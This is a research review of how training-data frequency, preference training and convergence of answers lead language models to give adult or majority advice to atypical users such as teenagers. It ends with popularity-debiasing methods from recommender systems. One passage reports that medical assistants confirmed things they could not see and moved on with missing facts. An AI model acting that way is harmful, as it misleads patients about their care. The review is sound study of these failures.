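| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 36.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 55.1% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 45.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 78.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.1% | 80.4% | 0% |
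| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 57.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 53.0% | 0% |

In most settings, more than half of the errors came from models that had answered both factual questions correctly. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal but made little difference to GPT-5.2. Gemini's error rates may be low partly because it helped write the questions.

A simple preference for famous people doesn't explain the errors. Hu and colleagues estimated each scientist's fame from the length, views and links of their Wikipedia page. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of questions, yet every model made fewer mistakes on those questions than on the rest. With high reasoning, GPT-5.2 got 8.2% of them wrong, compared with 13.5% of the others. The researchers think the errors come from particular associations, such as a strong link between one scientist and an award that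 both scientists have won. If the same holds for advice, the number of pages written for adults would matter less than how strongly the words in a question are linked to the adult recommendation.

They also wrote 500 questions about everyday decisions, which are closer to advice. One example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which is good advice for most short trips, but the car has to be there to be washed. Error rates on the 500 questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The researchers designed the questions to elicit such mistakes, so the rates don't show how often models make them in ordinary use. The researchers also didn't measure how often any of the associations appear in the training text.

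### How strong does a cue have to be?

Three of the same researchers later proposed a formula for this competition. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, divide it into two parts, which for exercise advice would be:

odds of youth advice = (frequency of youth guidance / frequency of adult advice) × (p(question | youth guidance) / p(question | adult advice))

The first ratio is how common youth guidance is overall relative to adult advice. The second is how much more likely the question's wording is to accompany youth guidance than adult advice. If adult advice appears 100 times as often in the training text, the first ratio is 1/100, so the second must be greater than 100 for youth guidance to be the more probable answer.

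| How much likelier the cue is with youth guidance | Odds of youth advice | Probability of youth advice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| 100 times | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 500 times | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 2,000 times | 20 to 1 | 95% |

A large imbalance doesn't guarantee bad advice, because a specific cue can outweigh it. "I am 15" ought to be a strong cue, since few people write that on a page meant for adults. The number 15 alone would be much weaker, because adult exercise pages are full of phrases like "15 minutes a day". Two weak cues can also outweigh the imbalance together. If they are independent and each is 20 times more likely to appear with youth guidance, the pair is 400 times more likely to, and the probability of youth advice rises from 17% with one cue to 80% with both.

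The formula assumes that the model knows both recommendations, that the rest of the prompt favours neither, and that the associations in the model match those in its training text. The original version also includes a constant factor, which is set to 1 in the table. Tong and colleagues don't claim that frequency alone determines which answer the model gives.

This formula is compatible with the overshadowing law's prediction about popularity. If the cue stays the same and adult advice becomes more common, the probability of adult advice follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the ratio. The curve flattens at the ends, as a probability should, but its middle is nearly straight, so over a limited range it would look like the line Zhang and colleagues found.

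The two accounts differ on long questions, though. In the odds formula, words that are equally likely with either kind of advice cancel out, so padding a question with them should not change the advice. Under the overshadowing law, padding makes errors more common. Researchers could test this easily by adding neutral sentences to a teenager's question and checking whether the advice changes.

Tong and colleagues showed that individual phrases can change whether a model answers correctly. They took 91 ScientistQA questions that Llama 3.1 had answered wrongly and sampled ten new answers to each, of which 37.9% were right. When they blanked out the phrase that most favoured the wrong scientist, by replacing the model's internal representation of it with an average one, 52.4% were right. When they instead blanked out a phrase that favoured the right scientist, only 15.4% were right. The experiment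 shows that phrases can push the model towards different answers, but not where their influence came from.

### Changing how often a fact appears

To test whether frequency causes the tilt, the same researchers wrote their own training text about 50 pairs of invented people, with 40 sentences per person. One person in each pair appeared with one institution in two sentences and with another in up to 28. For the other person, these counts were swapped. The remaining sentences contained neutral facts. The researchers then trained the last four layers of three existing models on this text.

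In the test, the models chose between the two people after being given a short biography of each. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so it couldn't distinguish the two people, and a different fact determined the right answer. The score was how much the models' preference for the wrong person changed when the researchers swapped one institution for the other in both biographies. It would be zero if training frequency had no influence.

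| Model | 2 sentences for each institution | 15 against 2 | 28 against 2 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.131 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

The slope is how much the score rises, along a fitted straight line, from equal exposure to the most unequal exposure. It was positive in all nine runs, three for each model. Only the frequencies changed between conditions, so this is the most direct evidence that repetition can cause a model to favour one answer, even when the repeated detail is irrelevant to the question.

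The slope was about ten times as steep for Ministral as for Llama. The scores are averages of log probability per token of the person's name, so Ministral's 0.564 means that switching the institution multiplied the relative likelihood of the wrong name by about 1.8 per token. For Llama, the factor was less than 1.1. For an illustrative name of four tokens, the total factors would be roughly 10 and 1.3. A model that exactly reproduced the training frequencies would have a factor of 14 × 14, or 196. The same imbalance can therefore affect models very differently, and a count of web pages would not be enough to predict the strength of the tilt.

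Tong and colleagues present the experiment as a test of the first ratio in their formula, how common each association is overall. But every person appeared in 40 sentences, and the experiment varied how often each institution appeared with them, which seems at least as close to the second ratio. So the experiment doesn't directly test what happens when one kind of advice is simply more common than another. The researchers also note that further training on invented people does not reproduce what happens in pretraining.

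### Why frequency is not the whole explanation

Some sources influence a model more than others, even when their claims are repeated equally often. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people and fine-tuned Llama 2 on them. Each version of a person's life appeared in five texts, but the two versions were written in different styles, such as those of a newspaper and a novel. A model that relied only on frequency would favour each version half the time. Llama 2 favoured the newspaper version over the novel 63.9% of the time and over social media 60.7% of the time. It also favoured correctly spelled text over misspelled text 59.5% of the time.

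Expert guidance is mostly formal and well spelled, so each page may influence a model more than a forum post does. That could help a dietitian's advice compete with a fad diet. It would not help much with exercise, because the adult target also comes from formal sources, and the WHO lists it on the same page as the target for the particular group.

The preference for formal text doesn't seem to be fixed, either. Li and colleagues suspected that models learn to favour the kinds of text that usually agree with the rest of their training text. To test this, they added more biographies that supported one side or the other. The preference disappeared when the added texts supported newspapers and novels equally, and reversed when they supported the novels nine to one. A model might therefore learn to give less weight to sources that often contradict the majority. If it learned to treat specialist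 pages on adolescent health this way, their guidance would be at a double disadvantage, though the experiments didn't test this.

Consistency also matters within a body of advice. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct answer's share of the probability:

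share = p(correct) / (p(correct) + sum of p(every possible wrong answer))

A model that only reproduced the training frequencies would give the correct answer 50% of the time. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 59.0% of the time. When the errors all followed a single false rule, the share was 48.8%, and most of the small gap below 50% arose because the wrong answers were shorter. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed a similar contrast. With another false rule, which changed only one step of the solution, the model still favoured the correct answer, so making errors consistent doesn't always remove that preference.

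For consistent rules, frequency mattered much more than correctness. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons. When 80% did, it preferred the false answer in 90%.

### Adult advice as a consistent rival

Adult exercise advice resembles Krestnikov's consistent rule far more than his random errors. Many pages give the same figure of 150 minutes, often with the same explanation. The figure is also correct for adults, so a model would not learn from those pages to treat it as a mistake. On this evidence, training would not favour youth guidance just because it is right for adolescents.

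The comparison with Krestnikov's experiments is closest when the user doesn't mention age. In those experiments, the right and wrong solutions followed exactly the same problem, so nothing in the problem indicated which would come next. But pages for adolescents usually mention the age group, so a model can learn both recommendations and use the age to choose between them.

Fad diets are different because they contradict one another. Suppose that 30% of pages about weight loss for teenagers give the expert recommendation, and the other 70% are split equally among ten fads. Each fad has 7%, so the expert recommendation is the most common answer. A chatbot that always gave the most probable answer would give the right one, while a chatbot that picked answers in proportion to their probability would recommend a fad 70% of the time. If all the wrong pages promoted the same diet, the first chatbot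 would always recommend it, and the second would still do so 70% of the time.

Krestnikov shows that this division can also mislead researchers who compare the correct answer with only one of many wrong ones. The correct answer can then win easily even when the model has no preference for correct answers as such. For a model with 86 million parameters, this comparison gave the correct answer 77.6% instead of 59.0%. A study of advice should therefore count all the unsuitable recommendations a chatbot gives, not just the most common one.

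### Number of mentions or share of the text?

A model might fail to give a rare recommendation because the recommendation appears too few times in the training text for the model to learn it, or because competing advice appears much more often. Only the second explanation would apply to guidance that is documented well enough for the model to learn but is still in the minority.

| Pages with youth guidance | Pages with adult advice | If only the number of youth pages matters | If only the ratio matters |
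|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Poor recall | Little tilt |
| 10 | 1,000 | Poor recall | Strong tilt |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | Good recall | Strong tilt |

The research on recall suggests that the number of times a statement appears matters, while the research on overshadowing suggests that the ratio of common to rare statements matters. In Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning tasks, errors rose when a set had 100 common statements instead of two, even though it still had one rare statement. The dose experiment also kept the weaker association at two sentences throughout.

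Neither experiment covers the last row of the table, where even the less common guidance appears on many pages. A model trained on only one or two mentions of the youth target could easily confuse it with something else, but a model trained on 10,000 pages of it might never do so, even at the same ratio of 100 to 1. Zhang and colleagues argue that overshadowing can affect knowledge that isn't rare, but their controlled tests can't establish this for guidance that appears on thousands of pages. The last row is probably realistic for exercise and aspirin, while guidance for a rare disease might be closer to the second row.

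The answer would also affect the remedy, because adding pages of youth guidance would raise both the number of such pages and their share of the training text, whereas removing pages written for adults would raise only the share.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that could help with part of this. It uses 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which web pages disagree to check whether a model has retained the different accounts or only one. A similar test for advice would ask a model for every recommendation it can give on a topic. This would distinguish minority guidance that the model has not retained from guidance that it can give but leaves out of its usual answers.

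### What a direct test on advice would need

None of the studies described here counts how often adult and adolescent recommendations appear in a training corpus and compares those counts with the advice a model gives. The claim that repetition leads to unsuitable advice is therefore an inference from experiments with invented people, random tokens and mathematics, supported by studies of related questions that used real text.

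Commercial chatbots are hard to use for such a study because, as *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) notes, developers rarely disclose their training data. But the OLMo model and its training corpus, Dolma, are both public, and tools exist for counting phrases in large corpora. Researchers could choose 50 recommendations that differ between adults and adolescents, count the pages that support each version, and ask the model every question twice, once as a 15-year-old and once as a 35-year-old. If repetition matters, the model should give the 15-year-old adult advice more often on topics where adult pages outnumber adolescent ones by a wider margin, even when it can state the adolescent guidance if asked directly.

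That would still be a correlation. Topics with little adolescent guidance may also be topics on which experts disagree or age matters less. To rule out these explanations, the researchers would have to train copies of the same model on text that differed only in the ratio of adult to adolescent pages, and separately vary the total number of adolescent pages.

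## Does training on human preferences strengthen it?

After pretraining, developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This could strengthen the model's leaning towards common advice, because raters may like what is familiar and most of them don't belong to the groups that need different advice. It could also weaken that leaning by teaching the model to ask who the user is and to mention exceptions.

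### From comparisons to an assistant

Raters choose the better of two answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. The usual formula, known as Bradley–Terry, is:

p(A beats B) = e^score(A) / (e^score(A) + e^score(B))

If the reward model scores answer A one point higher than answer B, raters should choose A 73% of the time. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the original model, and a number called β sets the size of the penalty. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the assistant on the pairs of answers that raters compared, without a separate reward model.

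Expert guidance has no special place in this process. It affects the result only if raters know it and choose accordingly.

### A taste for familiar text

People tend to like text that is easy to process and resembles what they have read before. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, express this as a bonus for typical text:

reward = true quality + α × log p_base(answer)

Here p_base is the probability that the pretrained model gives to the answer, and α is the strength of the raters' taste for the typical. When training balances reward against the penalty, the best achievable model is already known from earlier work:

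p_new(answer) ∝ p_base(answer) × e^(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Substituting the first formula into the second turns the bonus into an extra power of p_base:

p_new(answer) ∝ p_base(answer)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality / β)

Any positive α makes the power greater than one, which favours answers that were already common. If the pretrained model gives adult advice 80% of the time and equally good youth advice 20% of the time, a power of two gives them weights of 0.64 and 0.04, so the adult share rises to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 94%.

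If raters recognise that the youth advice is better for a 15-year-old, the quality term favours that advice. In this example, the youth advice would need a quality advantage of 1.4β to match the adult advice without the bonus, and 2.8β with it. The bonus therefore matters most when raters can't tell which advice is right, which may happen often with specialist guidance.

To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which answers have separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. It tests whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful in 6,874 pairs with equal correctness ratings. The estimate was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained model measured typicality. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival.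 Some of this effect may not be bias, because typical text may also be clearer, which the correctness ratings would not capture.

The estimate also can't be used directly in the formula, because it uses the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, 0.57 becomes about 0.003. With an illustrative β of 0.1, the power would then be 1.03 instead of 6.7, and the adult share would rise from 80% to only about 81%. The preference for typical text seems real, but its effect on long answers could be small.

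The formula applies to the probability of each complete answer, not of each recommendation. Suppose the adult advice had eight wordings, each with a probability of 10%, and the youth advice had one wording with a probability of 20%. Squaring these probabilities would give 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 for the adult advice and 0.04 for the youth advice, so the adult share would fall from 80% to 67%. Sharpening helps the advice with the most standard wording, which may not be the most common advice overall.

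### When a mild majority outvotes a strong need

Raters also differ. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model isn't given, such as the rater's age or income. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, provided it has enough data and the pairs of answers are chosen at random. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that raters choose it over an alternative.

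This rule doesn't measure how strongly each person prefers an answer. In the invented example below, 100 people compare two answers about aspirin. Ninety are adults who slightly prefer a plain answer. The other ten are under 16 and need the warning about Reye's syndrome.

| Answer | Benefit to each adult | Benefit to each under-16 | Total benefit | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0 | 90 | 90% |
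| With warning | 0 | 20 | 200 | 10% |

The warning does more than twice as much good as the plain answer, but the reward model learns to score the plain answer 2.2 points higher, so training discourages the warning. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less.

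With three or more answers, the majority's favourite doesn't always win. Suppose 60% of raters rank the plain answer first, the warning second and a refusal last, while 40% rank the warning first, the refusal second and the plain answer last. The plain answer beats each of the others 60% of the time. The warning beats the plain answer 40% of the time and the refusal every time, so it wins with an average of 70%. The result depends on which answers developers show to raters as well as on who the raters are.

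A better algorithm can't fully solve this, because a choice between two answers doesn't show how strong the preference was. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such choices alone. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Their experiment with real ratings concerned safety. Some raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful, but the reward model's data did not show which instruction a rater had followed. When trained only on the harmlessness choices, the model scored a dangerous answer above a safe one in 3.7% of tests. When trained on both kinds, it did so in 25.1%. The researchers then had a model predict a range of scores for each answer. Judging answers by the low end of that range cut this model's rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without making it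 worse at identifying helpful answers. Such a range might also flag advice that suits most people but fails a few, though only if the raters include some of those few.

When a user writes "I am 15", the age is part of the reward model's input. The theorem then matters less than whether raters know that the guidance for a 15-year-old is different.

### How similar are the answers?

If preference training narrows advice, different users should get increasingly similar answers. The best-known measurements of similarity mostly concern creative writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means nearly identical meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Averages between different models ranged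 from 0.71 to 0.82. The requests came from a larger collection in which 58% asked for creative content, such as slogans and metaphors.

Two answers to the same request will be somewhat alike because they share a topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20–32% of pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity even when the answers expressed different ideas. Pairs in the original paper did so two to three times as often, so a shared topic doesn't fully explain their similarity. But neither team collected human answers, which might also be alike. Both teams found that models asked for a metaphor about time mostly compare it to a river.

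*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and people gave advice on 1,280 situations described on Reddit, classifying each reply by its approach. Between 91.3% and 99.8% of the replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were reassuring while respecting the person's own judgement, compared with 46.2% of the human replies. People more often challenged the poster or gave purely practical help.

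More varied advice wasn't always better, though. When the researchers trained a model to imitate the Reddit replies, experienced advice-givers ranked its answers above the original model's only about a quarter of the time. The classification also covers how advice is given rather than what it recommends, so a reassuring reply could recommend either 150 or 420 minutes of exercise.

### Much of the narrowing comes earlier

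Developers rarely release intermediate versions of their models, but the makers of OLMo 3 did, so Kumar and colleagues could measure the share of reassuring replies after each stage of training.

| Version of OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters) | Reassuring replies |
|---|---|
| Pretrained | 26.9% |
| After instruction tuning | 70.2% |
| After preference training (DPO) | 78.2% |
| Final | 74.0% |

Most of the change came with instruction tuning, before the model had learned from any comparisons. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found the same pattern in the similarity of answers from two families of models. Similarity was already high after instruction tuning, and the later stages raised it only modestly.

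They argue that the tendency is already present in the pretrained model. To test this, they fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on about 1,000 examples, 30 of which showed the format of a metaphor without using any of the five test topics. The model still favoured one image for four of the five topics. In a preliminary check, how often something appeared in the pretraining text did not by itself predict what the models converged on.

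Other results suggest that preference training plays a larger role. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After post-training, 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, each got answers that all had the same meaning. This isn't a problem when the shared answer is correct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' answers vary too much, so narrowing isn't inevitable.

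A narrow default would do little harm if mentioning age reliably changed the answer. But *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reviews evidence that instruction-tuned models are harder to steer through the prompt than their pretrained versions. In one of the studies it describes, models' reliance on prompt information that contradicted memorised facts rose early in instruction tuning, then fell as tuning continued.

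### Learning to ask and to make exceptions

Preference training might also discourage models from asking questions. A rater usually judges a single reply, and a question about age delays the answer for the many adults who would get the same advice anyway. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) found that preference training made models less likely to check for shared understanding, for example by asking for clarification. *STaR-GATE* (2024) suggests that models learn to answer from the first message alone because the training rewards single replies.

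Developers can choose to reward other behaviour. HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, scores health conversations against criteria written by doctors. According to *Medmarks* (2026), the test's themes include noticing that important information is missing and asking for it. HealthBench's most carefully validated criteria cover critical behaviour such as referring people to emergency care. If developers use criteria like these as rewards, doctors' judgement can replace the preferences of most ordinary raters.

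Newer models do much better on parts of this test. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o failed to adjust its advice to local health conditions in 13.7% of the relevant cases, compared with 5.3% for the standard GPT-5 and none for its reasoning version. Errors in urgent cases fell from 20.6% to 1.8% and 0.4%, respectively. These models differ in much more than preference training, so the figures don't show what caused the improvement. Progress also isn't automatic. On the mental-health conversations in HealthBench, *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) scores Claude Fable 5 at 0.591, slightly below Claude Opus 5 at 0.620.

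Whether models ask for missing facts depends heavily on the setting. *PSEBench* (2026) gave models 1,362 patient-safety incident reports that each lacked a necessary fact, and an explicit way to ask for it. GPT-5.5 and most Claude and Gemini models asked roughly one question per case. Many others, including DeepSeek-R1, often did not ask, and three specialised medical models almost never did. Llama 3.1 8B asked four or more questions in most cases but seldom asked about the missing fact. By contrast, Su and Cardie found that Claude models in ordinary use asked for clarification on 5% of ambiguous questions, though those models were older and had no special way to ask.

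Prompting can also help. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a prompt that tells models to identify missing information, ask focused questions and state their assumptions. The prompt raised the HealthBench Professional scores of all four models tested, even after an adjustment for longer answers. The developers then trained their own medical model on answers written with it. However, *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that this version of HealthBench contains questions from clinicians, who are more likely than a teenager to know which details matter.

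Models can also proceed as if they had the missing facts. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026), seven models helped patients with care after an operation. They often confirmed things they could not see, for example that an object was tape. Their average error rate was 68% with the conversation alone and 55% when they also had the procedure and a care handout. Knowing the procedure made some models move on to the next step too early, because they still didn't know whether the patient had finished the current one.

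### Which effect wins for atypical users?

Nobody has tracked how advice for a particular group changes across the stages of training, so the effect of preference training on atypical users is unknown. The closest evidence conflicts. OpenAI's models improved on HealthBench between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk answers in real ChatGPT conversations rose over the same versions. The results may differ because doctors wrote HealthBench to check for exceptions they thought of, while real users may not mention the fact that makes them an exception.

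The stage-by-stage results suggest that preference training is more likely to add to an existing default than to create one. But they cover the similarity of answers to open-ended requests and the tone of advice, and answers could become more alike or more reassuring while the recommendations improved. Researchers could test the effect on recommendations directly by asking each public version of OLMo 3 questions as a 15-year-old and counting how often it gives the adult recommendation. A rise between the instruction-tuned and DPO versions would suggest that preference training strengthens the default. Researchers should also ask the questions without stating an age, and count a clarifying question or a correct note about under-16s as a success, because training by doctors' criteria ought to help most when the age is missing.

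## What has reduced popularity bias in recommender systems?

Most remedies for popularity bias change how a recommender is trained, though some only reorder its finished list. In published tests, giving rare data more weight has helped niche users slightly, and training separate models for those users has usually helped more. Some methods recommend less popular items without making the recommendations suit anyone better.

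### Weighting ratings by how rarely they appear

People mostly rate films they chose to watch, so a film site has few ratings from people who would dislike a film. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, corrected for this with inverse-propensity weighting, which statisticians already used in surveys and observational studies. A rating's propensity is the probability that it appears in the data, and each rating counts in inverse proportion to it:

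estimated average error = sum over observed ratings of (error / propensity) / number of all user–film pairs

Suppose 50 of 100 horror fans and 5 of 100 romance fans rate a horror film. A program predicts every horror fan's rating perfectly and every romance fan's wrongly by two stars, so its true average error across all 200 fans is 1 star. The average over the 55 visible ratings is only (5 × 2) / 55, or 0.18. Weighting counts each romance fan's rating 20 times, because only 1 in 20 romance fans rated the film, and the estimate becomes (5 × 2 × 20) / 200, or 1.

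Schnabel and his co-authors showed that the plain average can even rank programs in the wrong order. In one test with about 5% of ratings visible, the worse of two programs had a true error of 0.102 stars and the better one had 0.026. The plain average estimated these errors as 0.011 and 0.173, while the weighted estimates matched the true errors.

The weighted estimate is less stable, however. If only two romance fans rated the horror film, the estimate would be 0.4, and if eight did, it would be 1.6. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) reduces this problem by capping the propensities, so that a few rare observations can't dominate the estimate. The method also needs accurate propensities, which researchers have to estimate on most sites. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) calls checking such estimates an open problem.

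Inverse-propensity weighting has had mixed results. Schnabel and his co-authors used it to predict ratings substantially better than methods that ignored the missing data. But it did badly in a comparison in *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Each program ranked 20 films, two of which the user had chosen. With inverse-propensity weighting, the top pick was one of those two 9.8% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 32.8% for a standard recommender.

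Ordinary test data can make debiasing look worse than it is, because the data is also skewed towards popular items. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) therefore recommends testing on data in which all items are equally common. But skewed test data can't fully explain the weighted program's poor result, since the program also did much worse than other debiasing methods on the least popular half of the films.

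### Giving more weight to poorly served users

Another approach weights users instead of ratings. In *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems*, Li (2023) first trained an ordinary model and measured how well it recommended items to each user. He then retrained it, giving the worst-served users up to 80 times the weight of the best-served. The table shows how ranking quality changed at that setting.

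| Dataset | Worst-served fifth | Best-served fifth | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | +3.9% | −1.1% | +0.8% |
| Beer | +3.0% | −2.5% | −2.5% |
| Digital music | +5.5% | −5.2% | +0.1% |
| Musical instruments | +4.5% | −2.9% | +0.1% |

Recommendations improved for the worst-served users on all four datasets, with almost no loss of overall accuracy on three of them. Li also tried giving the extra weight to users whose histories were least like other people's. That lowered overall accuracy on every dataset, and on the film and beer datasets it made recommendations worse even for the worst-served fifth of users. Some people with unusual histories already get good recommendations, so giving them extra weight is wasted.

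The gains in the table may be partly due to chance. Li chose the worst-served fifth of users by their test scores under the first model, and some of them may have scored badly only because of how that model happened to train. Those users would probably have scored better under any new model. When he grouped users by similarity instead, the same weighting raised ranking quality for the least typical fifth by 3.1% on films and about 0.2% on the two music datasets, but lowered it by 2.9% on beer.

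Recommender systems may be unable to serve very unusual users well. In an earlier experiment, Li used people's written reviews to help a model represent their tastes. This improved predictions for many users but hardly helped the 10% whose predictions were worst.

### Separate models for niche users

Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning*, compared reweighting with methods that train many models. They scored how mainstream each user was by comparing the user's history with everyone else's:

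similarity of two users = items both chose / items either chose

Pan and his co-authors sorted users by a mainstream score and divided them into five equal groups. A user's mainstream score is their average similarity to all other users. If one person has watched films A, B and C, and another has watched B, C, D and E, they share two films out of five and their similarity is 0.4.

Niche users may get worse recommendations for two reasons. One is that other people's data are a poor guide to unusual tastes and can even mislead the model. The other is that niche users' recommendations need more training to reach their best quality. On the MovieLens dataset, quality for the most mainstream group peaked after about 60 passes through the training data, while the least mainstream group needed nearly 300. A developer who stops training when average quality peaks may therefore stop too early for niche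 users.

All the methods in the comparison build on the same neural network. The reweighting method trains one network and gives niche users more weight. Local fine-tuning trains a general network, then adjusts a separate copy for each user, or 6,040 copies for MovieLens. LOCA blends 100 networks, each built around a selected user.

Pan's own method, TALL, also blends 100 networks, but trains them together. Each network's share of the blend depends on its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the user's held-back choices:

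share of network k = e^(1 / loss of k) / sum over all networks of e^(1 / loss)

If two networks had losses of 0.5 and 1, their shares would be 73% and 27%. After an initial period, TALL also gives more weight to users for whom its predictions are still improving quickly.

The table shows ranking quality from 0 to 1. A list of 20 items scores higher when the items the user chose are nearer the top.

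| Method | Films, least mainstream fifth | Films, most mainstream fifth | Films, everyone | Yelp, least mainstream fifth | CDs, least mainstream fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.235 | 0.455 | 0.326 | 0.069 | 0.110 |
| Reweighting | 0.245 | 0.453 | 0.328 | 0.070 | 0.113 |
| LOCA | 0.255 | 0.462 | 0.331 | 0.072 | 0.134 |
| Local fine-tuning | 0.271 | 0.466 | 0.342 | 0.074 | 0.134 |
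| TALL | 0.275 | 0.473 | 0.346 | 0.077 | 0.139 |

For the least mainstream fifth of users, reweighting raised recommendation quality by 4% on films, 2% on Yelp's business reviews and 3% on CDs. Local fine-tuning raised it by 15%, 8% and 22%, and also improved overall accuracy. However, a version of local fine-tuning that used less compute, with 100 networks, did very slightly worse than reweighting for Yelp's least mainstream users.

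In both the film results and Li's, reweighting improved recommendations for poorly served or unusual users by 3–4%. Li's results are more favourable mainly because they show that the choice of whom to favour matters.

The local methods also had far more computing capacity than the single reweighted network, which could explain some of their advantage. But extra capacity alone didn't produce the full gain. On films, a conventional blend of networks raised the least mainstream group's score to 0.251 and slightly lowered the overall average. With Pan's rule for sharing out the blend, the group's score was 0.271 without extra weight for slow learners. Adding that weight after an initial waiting period raised the score only to 0.275, and adding it from the start lowered the score to 0.257.

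TALL helped mainstream users as well, so it did little to close the gap between the groups. The difference between the most and least mainstream fifths narrowed from 0.219 to 0.199 on films, but widened from 0.067 to 0.073 on Yelp and from 0.050 to 0.062 on CDs. This is consistent with Pan's stated goal of raising the lowest scores without lowering the others. Similarly, getting better advice matters more for a teenager than narrowing the gap with adults.

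### Matching each user's taste for the popular

A developer can also re-rank a model's recommendations without changing the model. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) proposes doing this so that the mix of popular and obscure items matches the user's history. If 20% of the films a person had watched were very popular, 40% moderately popular and 40% obscure, a matching list of ten would have two, four and four. In practice, the program balances this match against each film's predicted relevance.

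This calibration matches only the popularity of items, so a fan of obscure horror films could get a perfectly calibrated list of obscure romances. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) acknowledges this limitation.

Schirmer and colleagues' method, SPREE, adjusts the popularity of each user's recommendations by changing the model's internal activity as it runs, without retraining it. They feed a transformer-based recommender artificial histories of very popular items and of very obscure ones, then take the difference between the model's average internal activity for the two sets. This difference gives a direction inside the model that corresponds to popularity. SPREE estimates whether each user's recommendations are too popular or too obscure and shifts the activity along that direction to correct the error, by an amount that depends on the error's size.

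SPREE reduced the mismatch between users' recommendations and their histories by 4% to 16% on four datasets, mostly with little loss of accuracy. Pushing every user's recommendations away from popular items by the same amount increased the mismatch by 143% on visits to places in Tokyo and by 106% on the smaller of two film datasets. The model already leaned slightly towards obscure films, so pushing it further could easily increase the mismatch. GPT-4 similarly went too far towards obscure films when Lichtenberg and his co-authors asked it for niche ones.

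### Subtracting what popularity alone would predict

Causal methods try to separate a user's interests from the effect of popularity. Li, Yang and their co-authors do this for language models with NPRec, which adds short written guidelines to the prompt without changing the model.

A language model first reads users' histories and writes guidelines that describe their tastes, such as a liking for family films. A separate program scores how well each guideline fits a user and a candidate item. It then repeats the calculation with the user and item blanked out, so that only the item's popularity remains:

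corrected score = score with user, item and popularity − β × score with popularity alone

β sets how strongly the program corrects for popularity. Suppose β is 1 and "likes 1990s dramas" scores 0.8 with all the information and 0.6 with popularity alone. Subtracting the second score from the first leaves 0.2. "Likes dramas about overcoming injustice" scores 0.6 and 0.1, which leaves 0.5, so the program ranks this more specific guideline higher. CoDA, the method for countering knowledge overshadowing, makes a similar comparison when it hides part of the question.

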